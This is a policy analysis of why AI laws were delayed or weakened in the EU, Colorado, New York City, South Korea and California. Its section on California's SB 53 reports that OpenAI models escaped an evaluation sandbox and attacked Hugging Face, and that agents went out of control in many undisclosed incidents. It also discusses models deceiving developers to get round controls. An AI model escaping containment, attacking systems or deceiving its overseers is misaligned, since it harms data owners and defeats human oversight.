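Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities. Many missed the deadline, and the number still late depends on what one counts. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a final single point of contact. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent names still awaiting a national decision. In early August, Denmark had not yet named a supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

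By 25 November only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked an authority, according to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament. If so, 24 of the 27 states had one, nearly 16 months after the deadline. Some states probably caught up in the autumn, but the two counts also measure different things, since a government can choose an authority long before it finishes the paperwork. The Greens were campaigning against the gaps and had no reason to leave a state off their list, so the true number is more likely to be below three than above it. The count also doesn't show whether the 24 authorities have the staff to carry out inspections.

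Belgium's digital minister attributed the country's delay to its sector-based approach, in which a telecoms regulator works alongside several other bodies, and said that formally appointing them all took more legal work. The government had set money aside, but parliament had not yet scheduled a vote on the bill, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The delay therefore came from the number of bodies and the need for a national law, and more money would not have removed either.

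Although the Act is a regulation, it has led to a good deal of national legislation. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half apply the Act.

The harmonised standards were late too. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission reported that companies still lacked standards for the high-risk requirements. In March 2026 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament research briefing, still described the standards as delayed. Experts in these bodies work by consensus, so the Commission can set a deadline but has no good way to enforce it.

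The Commission also missed deadlines for work it could do alone. It was due to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by February 2026. It published a draft in May and took comments until 23 July, ten days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Its guidance on reporting serious incidents was due by August 2025, but it opened a consultation on a draft only in late September and had not finished the guidance by the following summer. In November 2026 it was still collecting comments on a template for the assessments some users of high-risk systems must make of how those systems affect people's rights.

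### The amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the Act before the high-risk duties began. The EU calls the resulting regulation the AI Omnibus, but it is a set of amendments, not a comprehensive statute. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, and the text appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the August deadline it postponed. By then, a company preparing to meet the original deadline would have spent heavily.

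The Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk uses begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and those for products 12 months after. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. If it had confirmed this in March 2027, companies would have had to comply with the rules on high-risk uses that September. The adopted text makes the latest dates the only ones, as the technology trade association CCIA Europe had asked. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they delay the duties by the full period even if the standards arrive early.

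They also offer no protection if the standards arrive late. The classification guidelines are now due in August 2027, four months before companies must follow the rules on high-risk uses. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA already want more time and have asked for the duties to begin a year after the standards are in place. Companies may come to expect another extension, as TSA thought the American public did with REAL ID.

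### A narrow ban inside a broad statute

The same amendment added a ninth prohibition, on "nudification" tools. Early in 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on X, to create thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. The Commission's May review identified a possible gap in the Act, and legislators filled it in the amendment they were already negotiating. The ban began on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), about four months after the amendment took effect.

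The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that suppliers of AI systems must have adequate technical safeguards against this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Authorities will have to decide what "adequate" means for an image generator that millions of people use for other purposes.

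The ban, a narrow rule on one practice, went from an identified gap to a binding duty in just over six months. That looks like a success for incremental lawmaking, but the ban relied on the comprehensive statute. The Act already had definitions, a scale of fines and a system of supervision, so legislators had to write little more than the prohibition. They could also attach it to a bill that needed to pass before August, much as the sponsors of REAL ID attached it to an emergency spending bill. And few people were willing to defend the tools in public.

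The ban also inherited the statute's enforcement problems. A week before it began, 81 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to enforce the ban without waiting for complaints and to take legal action against states without an authority. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who helped start the letter, called a ban without enforcement a "scarecrow". The ban was a narrow amendment and quick to enact, but it still depended on authorities that governments were supposed to name more than a year earlier.

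### Unready or unwanted

The Commission and industry groups attribute the delay to a lack of compliance tools. The Commission said its consultations showed that companies would face much higher costs if the duties began without standards, guidance or authorities. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said its members must be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the rules apply. The evidence for these gaps is strong, and the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of fixing them.

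Civil society groups saw the proposal as deregulation. Shortly before the Commission published it, campaigners and trade unions called for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the Act. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, later argued that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes. The proposal would also have removed companies' duty to register systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk, which the data protection authorities opposed too. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

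The Commission's own estimates give the critics some support. It expected the proposal to save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from replacing the AI literacy duty, which had been in force since February 2025 and did not depend on any missing standard. The later dates for high-risk systems accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

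The Commission could also have adopted its own "common specifications", which the Act allows if the standards bodies do not deliver, although these would have taken time to write as well. It did not publish an impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. EU guidelines call for an assessment whenever there is a choice between options, and writing the specifications instead of waiting for the standards was arguably such an option.

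But deregulation explains only some of what happened. Legislators did not change the duties on general-purpose models, although those duties fall on some of the world's richest companies. They added a prohibition and gave the AI Office more power. They also softened the literacy duty less than the Commission had proposed, so companies must still support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

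Most likely, the missing tools made some delay hard to avoid, while the push for competitiveness influenced how long the delay was and what else legislators changed. The governments and the Commission that proposed and approved the delay were also responsible for many of the gaps that justified it. This weakens every future deadline in the Act, because the institutions that miss a deadline can vote to postpone it.

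### Which features separate the parts

The Act has too few parts for a statistical test, but comparing them rules out some explanations. The number of organisations covered is a poor predictor of delay, since the literacy duty applied to nearly every organisation that supplies or uses AI and began on the earliest date in the Act. Covering many companies may still contribute to delay indirectly by increasing lobbying. Telecoms firms, small businesses and manufacturers all pressed for changes to the high-risk rules.

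The Act's dependence on technical detail explains the postponement better than its breadth does. The rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems both used broad terms that someone had to turn into specific requirements, and harmonised standards were not ready for either. For the models, the Act provided a temporary substitute, a code of practice that a single office could push to completion. Companies with high-risk systems had no substitute when the standards ran late. Legislators could include such a substitute in either a broad or a narrow law.

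The number of bodies that must act also matters, as the national authorities show most clearly. Naming an authority requires no technical standards and costs companies nothing, yet many states were late. Even if each of the 27 states had been fairly reliable, a few would probably have been late. The record was much worse, so the typical state must have found the task harder than it looked.

However, a single body can also be late. The Commission alone was responsible for the guidelines on high-risk systems, and in November 2025 it listed 12 sets of guidelines still in preparation. It had already finished its guidance for the prohibitions and for general-purpose models, whose dates came first. This resembles the triage that Knill and colleagues describe in overloaded agencies, except that the Act's staggered dates largely determined the order of work. The high-risk rules came last and needed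 the most guidance.

Some of that burden comes from breadth. One set of requirements has to fit software that sorts job applications and robots that assist surgeons, which makes the standards and guidelines harder to write. The requirements also overlap with existing laws on medical devices, machinery and aviation. In March 2026 several business groups asked for the AI rules on already regulated products to be moved into those sectoral laws. A European doctors' organisation warned that revising sectoral laws such as the one on medical devices could leave patients without the Act's safeguards. A law on hiring software alone would have avoided this dispute, but it would have left surgical robots to other laws.

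Splitting the Act would not have fixed the main delays. High-risk rules passed as a separate statute, with the same standards, guidelines and authorities, would probably have run just as late, and the rules on general-purpose models would have started on the same dates. The main difference would have been in how later amendments affected other rules. The literacy duty was simple and already in force, and it might have survived intact if legislators had not reopened the statute that contained it to fix something else.

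## Broad and narrow AI laws in Colorado, New York City and South Korea

Colorado's governor signed a comprehensive AI statute on 17 May 2024, four days before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. Legislators in both places postponed the strictest duties before they took effect. The EU kept those duties, while Colorado repealed most of its own. New York City had already passed a narrow law on software that screens job applicants, one of the uses Colorado wanted to regulate. South Korea brought a broad AI law into force on time in January 2026.

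### The cost of Colorado's 2024 act

The act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI that makes or helps make "consequential decisions" about people's jobs, schooling, loans, insurance, housing or health care. It required developers, who build such systems, and deployers, who use them on people, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This broadly means that a system treats people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) lists other duties, including impact assessments, risk management policies and disclosures to the state attorney general. Companies also had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, even if it made no decisions about them. These duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, which gave companies about twenty months to prepare.

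In its *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that the act would need no appropriation. The staff thought that the attorney general could handle complaints within the existing budget and that agencies could ask for money later. They also assumed that companies would obey the law and that few cases would reach the courts, so the estimate included no new money for checking whether companies complied.

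The state's Judicial Department disagreed with the estimate. It wanted $673,957 and 7.6 posts for the first year, and $650,241 and 7.3 posts for the second, mostly for probation services. It assumed that the act covered any work that an electronic system completed without a human, so each such system would need documentation and a risk assessment. The legislative staff set this aside because they read the term "artificial intelligence system" more narrowly. They explained in Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) that most state systems that decide on benefits follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, and they had assumed that the act applied to none of the systems then in use. The department's estimate of seven or eight new posts, rather than no cost, therefore depended on how the term was defined.

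By August 2025 the state's estimate of the act's cost to its agencies had risen to between $2.5 million and $5 million, according to Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* (2025). Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, remembered the fiscal note and could not understand the new figure. The governor's office replied that nobody would normally budget for a law two fiscal years ahead, and that the Judicial Department now expected costs of at least $1.4 million, up from $700,000. Some of that doubling may come from counting two years rather than one, since the department's two annual estimates from 2024 add up to $1.32 million.

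Many ordinary business programs also gained generative AI features after the act passed, and the state's information technology office had to catalogue them and assess their risks. A law on "AI systems" can thus become more expensive without anyone amending it. This could happen to a narrow law as well, but it could happen in more areas under a law that covers hiring, lending, health care and public benefits.

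The published explanations are mainly about the cost to the state as a user of AI, which would have been an unfunded mandate on its own agencies. Funding that mandate would not have given the attorney general staff to enforce the act against companies.

### From postponement to repeal

Governor Jared Polis criticised the act's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. A month later he, the attorney general and the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it before it took effect. A bill to amend it failed in the 2025 session. Polis then called a special session for August 2025, mainly to deal with a $1.2 billion budget shortfall, and put the act on the agenda. Legislators could not agree on what to change, so they delayed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026.

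On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Attorney General Philip Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises the company's six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted unequal treatment meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

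The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that some disparities will always appear in a system's results, so a company that fears liability will adjust the system by race or sex. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

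Weiser and xAI asked the court to pause enforcement of the act, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Under the order, the attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations of the 2024 act, or of any law that replaced it in that session, until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The injunction would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI has not yet made the request, and need not do so until 28 days after the state has adopted final rules.

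Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) instead counted the 28 days from the new law, which would have made xAI's deadline 11 June. The order's wording and the court record support the later date. By 16 November xAI had filed no such request, and the only entries in the court record since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

On 1 May legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. It passed both chambers by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

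| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems in consequential decisions | Automated technology that "materially influences" such decisions, with many exclusions |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No, though existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Yes | No |
| Notice of use, and explanation of a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, in simpler form |
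| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes, with limits |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Required by 1 January 2027 |
| Time to fix a violation before penalties | No fixed period | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Start | February 2026, then June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The new act requires less of companies than the old one, but the attorney general must write more rules and write them faster. The privacy laws that needed rules were usually the slow ones, so the new act may be more likely to take effect before its details are settled.

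### Cost, lobbying, litigation or drafting

The lawsuit came too late to have started the repeal. Polis convened a working group in autumn 2025 to draft a replacement and released its text in March 2026, judging by Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI sued in April. The case may have weakened those who wanted to keep the duty of care, since they faced a long court fight over it. But the pause also relieved the pressure on legislators, because companies no longer faced penalties from 30 June. The litigation has probably delayed the new act more than it helped repeal the old one.

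Cost to the state is a weak explanation too. The highest estimate, $5 million, was about 0.4% of the budget shortfall that legislators met to close. If the state's costs had been the main problem, they could have exempted state agencies and kept the duties for companies. Polis did cite high costs when he called the special session, but he meant costs to local governments and businesses as well as the state.

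Bad drafting led two branches of the same government to disagree about what an AI system was, and companies complained that they could not tell how to comply. The 2026 act partly fixes this by excluding spreadsheets, antivirus software, calculators and tools that only summarise information for a person to review. But legislators could have clarified the definition without dropping the impact assessments. They removed duties that were clear enough but whose cost companies disliked.

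The remaining explanation, opposition, fits the evidence best. Technology companies and business groups had criticised the act since 2024, and McDermott adds that some consumer advocates did as well. The opponents had an ally in Governor Polis. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that regretted the repeal, reports that he publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. In August 2025 Titone said that the obstacle was a federal government that no longer wanted any regulation, and that a shortage of time had little to do with it. Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, put some of the blame on the first, which he called "pretty aggressive" at the signing of the second, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

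It is harder to tell whether companies opposed the act's breadth or its strictness. The replacement covers much the same fields and passed easily, which suggests they opposed its strictness. But it also has special terms for industries that already had their own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine lists health care providers, insurers, lenders, schools and makers of medical devices among those with full or partial exemptions. A bill that covered only hiring would have affected these industries only as employers.

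The breadth of Colorado's 2024 act also set companies against one another. The act bound both developers and deployers, and each had reason to want the other held responsible when a system discriminated. The 2026 act divides liability according to fault, so a developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer never intended. Any law on AI that one company builds and another uses has to settle who is liable, even a law that covers only hiring software. But because Colorado's act covered many uses, the dispute delayed the rules for all of them.

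Colorado also has a narrow law on algorithmic discrimination, a 2021 statute that bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms and outside consumer data. The insurance commissioner has applied it to one kind of insurance at a time, beginning with life insurance in 2023. In 2026 legislators left it in place and decided that insurers who follow it generally satisfy the new act too. This history fits Lindblom's argument for small steps. But the insurance law also had an advantage that most narrow technology laws lack, because a specialist regulator already supervised every company it covered.

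### Rules for the replacement, with 0.4 of a post

Colorado legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for 2026–27, and nothing afterwards. Centrally paid costs such as insurance bring the total to $56,286. Legislative staff called the rulemaking "extensive", but 0.4 of a post is about 21 weeks of one lawyer's time, or about three weeks for each of the seven fields the act covers, from education to public benefits. Other lawyers in the office are presumably helping, but they have other laws to enforce. Once the rules are finished, the office must again investigate complaints within its existing budget.

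Weiser also had only seven and a half months from signature to the deadline, whereas an average federal rulemaking takes one to two years. His office collected informal comments until 13 July and filed proposed rules on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It promised a revised draft by 23 September but issued it on 6 October.

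It also chose to write rules for a second law, the Chatbot Safety Act, in the same proceeding. This narrow statute on conversational AI requires operators, among other things, to estimate users' ages and plan for conversations about suicide. The act does not require rules, but the office thought companies needed them, particularly on what to put in their annual reports. The same few lawyers are therefore splitting their time between a narrow law and a comprehensive one, both of which start on 1 January 2027.

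Technology, banking and other business groups objected to the tight schedule at the public hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that such a promise does not bind future decisions, which is a fair point because Weiser's second term ends in January and a successor will enforce the Act.

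The most consequential dispute is over when software "materially influences" a decision. The October draft would presume that it did if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision matched it. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its staff had independently examined substantial other information. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree. That is true, but without a presumption a company can exempt itself by saying that a human always makes the decision, as it can under New York City's law.

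Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. Kara Williams of EPIC testified that many of the rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. Because the two sides want opposite changes, any revision that satisfies one will probably lead the other to seek more changes.

In early December companies were apparently still preparing from the October draft. California's long-delayed rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules apply to fairly large companies whose systems substantially replace human judgment, while Colorado's act also covers systems that merely assist a decision, at organisations of any size. A company operating in both states must therefore work out which of its systems fall under each law.

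The April order matters more than the date in the statute. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to ask for its injunction. Even if the court rules just two months after that, the ban on enforcement will last into April. The ban also covers violations that happen in the meantime, so the state could penalise only later conduct. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The judge found that a pause would not harm anyone outside the case, which was reasonable for the weeks before the old act began but is doubtful for people whom an algorithm rejects in January.

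xAI may also drop the case, since the new act removed many of the provisions it attacked. EPIC thought this could make some or all of its claims moot, while McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act. The order sets no end date for the ban if xAI never files, so Weiser or his successor would probably have to ask the court to lift it.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

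New York City's Local Law 144 is simpler. An employer may use software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

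Slow rulemaking delayed the law's start from January to July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 study of AI auditing, the finished rules still leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The study also notes that an audit may leave out some periods of past data, as long as the public can see that choice.

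This can change the result. Suppose the tool above selected 30% of women in the first half of the year and, after an adjustment, 45% in the second half, while selecting 50% of men throughout. With equal numbers of candidates in each half, the ratio for the whole year is 0.75. Leaving out the first half raises it to 0.9. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the choice of months determines whether the tool's ratio falls below that threshold. An employer might have a good reason to leave out the old version, but an applicant comparing two employers' figures could easily be misled.

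Even auditors found the work difficult. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reported problems with the data the law requires, the demographic groups it includes and the reliability of the figures. They work for a firm that built software for these audits, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulties but also practical experience of them.

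*Null Compliance* found 18 audits among 391 employers. That count is a good measure of what applicants can see, but the compliance rate depends on how many of those employers used a covered tool. The rate would be nearly 50% if one in ten did and about 9% if half did.

A regulator could find out by asking employers, but the city department seldom did. The state comptroller's audit in December 2025 compared the department's review of 32 companies with the auditors' own. The department had found one case of non-compliance and the auditors found 17 possible ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate. None of the 17 had been proved, but the gap is too wide to come from a few borderline cases.

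According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. These are the most important employers to catch. Because the department relies mainly on complaints, an employer that fails to notify candidates as required also removes the evidence that might have led to an investigation.

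Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also kept incomplete records and has promised to adopt most of the auditors' 13 recommendations. If it does, the law will have gone about two and a half years without a serious attempt to enforce it.

These faults have little to do with breadth. The law covered one subject in one city, one department enforced it, and its main requirement was a calculation that fits on a page. Its narrowness did save it from the kind of campaign that ended Colorado's act, and employers may also have had little reason to oppose a law they could decide did not apply to them.

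### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned. It is a broad law that both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI or "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of high-risk systems and covers fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Providers of these systems must also manage risks and keep humans in charge. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have safety duties, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

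South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT wrote the detailed decree itself and finished it only shortly before the law began. The government started the law on schedule partly by suspending fines for at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a big technology company but serious for a small one.

When the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry body, surveyed 101 AI start-ups in December 2025, only about 2% had a plan for complying with the act. The group had an interest in showing that start-ups needed more time, but the result suggests that most of the small companies the act covers had done little to prepare before it came into force. Start-ups complained that its definitions were vague, and civil society groups complained that it does more for the businesses that use AI than for the people it is used to judge.

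The South Korean government was not issuing fines in 2026, so there is almost no evidence from that year about whether companies obey the act. Starting on time was still useful, because companies can prepare for duties that already exist and the ministry can learn which definitions cause confusion before it punishes anyone. The EU postponed its duties, which spared companies the work but also left nothing to learn from. If delay is measured by start dates, South Korea had none and the EU's high-risk rules were sixteen months late, although a company that ignored either set of rules in 2026 faced no fine.

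### Delay, money, enforcement and compliance

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | New York City | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Many sectors | Many sectors, with exemptions | Hiring and promotion | Many sectors |
| Enactment to planned start | 20 months | 7½ months | 13 months | 12 months |
| Delay | 5 months, then repeal | None yet | 6 months | None |
| Regulator | Attorney general, no new money | Attorney general, $46,190 for one year | Existing city department | Existing ministry |
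| Enforcement by December 2026 | Never began | Court order blocks it | Weak, mostly after complaints | Fines suspended |
| Evidence on compliance | None | None yet | Audits at 18 of 391 employers | About 2% of surveyed start-ups had a plan |

Colorado's broad law had the worst result of the three, and South Korea's, also broad, had the most punctual start. The two differed mainly in who supported them and what they demanded at the start. South Korea's national government wanted its act and controlled the ministry that had to carry it out. Colorado's governor wanted his state's act changed from the day he signed it, and the federal government went to court against it. South Korea's act also required companies to disclose and manage risks, with a small maximum fine, while Colorado's set penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation of a duty that companies found hard to interpret.

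Colorado's experience does not support the idea that a comprehensive law brings funding. Its first act came with no money, and its second funded less than half of one lawyer's position for one year. Both times, the legislature gave the work to an existing office, as New York City did with its narrow law. The EU's AI Act created a new regulator, but a state legislature with a budget gap may see little reason to do the same, particularly if its staff expect companies to comply without being prompted.

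Serious enforcement could begin in all three places in 2027. South Korea's suspension may end in January and Colorado's court order in the spring, and New York City's department has promised to look for violations itself. Colorado may be best placed to find out whether companies comply. Its new act makes developers and deployers keep records for three years, so the attorney general can ask a company to show which systems it used and on whom, even if it has posted nothing. New York City's investigators, by contrast, had to start from what employers chose to publish.

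## Laws and bills on frontier models: what the record predicts

Laws on frontier models cover very few companies, whereas Colorado's act covers almost any organisation that lets software influence decisions on jobs, loans or housing. California and New York impose their full duties only on developers that take in more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only very large training runs exceed. When four advocacy groups sued the industry in November 2026, they named five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

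State laws and bills on frontier models impose few duties, and those duties are similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in these laws and bills, from California to Massachusetts, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The laws can take effect before technical standards exist and don't depend on authorities in 27 countries, so most of what delayed the EU's high-risk rules doesn't apply to them.

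The special difficulty with frontier model laws is finding people who can judge what the companies submit. Anyone able to tell whether a laboratory has properly tested a model for skill with biological weapons can probably get a job at that laboratory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, provides an example in its list of contributors. One of its 13 writers now works for the California office that receives the companies' reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

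### California's SB 53 in its first year

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. It could take effect so quickly because companies write most of the detail themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the results and protect their models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and protect employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

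| Part of SB 53 | What it needs first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, model reports, protection for whistleblowers | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | A reporting channel at the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| Advice on updating the law's definitions | A study by the Department of Technology | Due by 1 January 2027 |
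| Anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers | Reports to summarise | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| Plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Money from the legislature | No legal effect until the money comes |

The bill appropriated no money. It gave about seven continuing duties to three existing bodies. It set no deadline for the most urgent one, opening the channel for incident reports, so the state could not miss one. CalCompute is the clearest example of a duty that cannot begin until it is funded. Even with funding, that section would produce only a plan for the computing cluster.

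The first serious test of the reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that the attack had reached five customer datasets. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the incidents on the statute's list count only if somebody dies or is hurt, or a catastrophe happens. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

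An incident can qualify without an injury if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There is an exception for evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exception as covering OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and nobody had asked them to evade OpenAI's own controls. Even if the exception didn't apply, the state would still have had to show both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

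California did act against OpenAI, but under more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

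The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. The state can also ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, which may matter more to a company of that size than any of these penalties.

Outsiders have tried to use the part of SB 53 that requires companies to keep their own promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance". In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A private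 group can only complain, because SB 53 leaves penalties to the attorney general. The groups that sued five developers in November also relied on the unfair competition law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", leaving the state to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The first year supports this. If the complaint is right, the 50 or more undisclosed incidents came to light because investigators asked about them. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the original, requested a stronger SB 53 in August.

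### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 53 exists because Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and to undergo yearly independent audits, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits for failing to take reasonable care. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to write rules on thresholds and audits by January 2027. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, also planned a public computing cluster but made it depend on an appropriation, as SB 53 later did.

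An analysis by the California Legislature calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. In Ohm's terms, the two bills differ mostly in substance, as Colorado's two acts did. SB 1047 also dealt only with the largest models. Newsom objected that it covered too little, because a law on only the biggest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He then signed SB 53, which has the same focus and reserves its main duties for companies above a revenue threshold.

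SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. But it would also have needed a new board and two sets of rules, and California's only comparable body, the privacy agency, finished its first rules nine months late. The law California passed instead has a weaker reporting duty but took effect on time.

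### New York's RAISE Act

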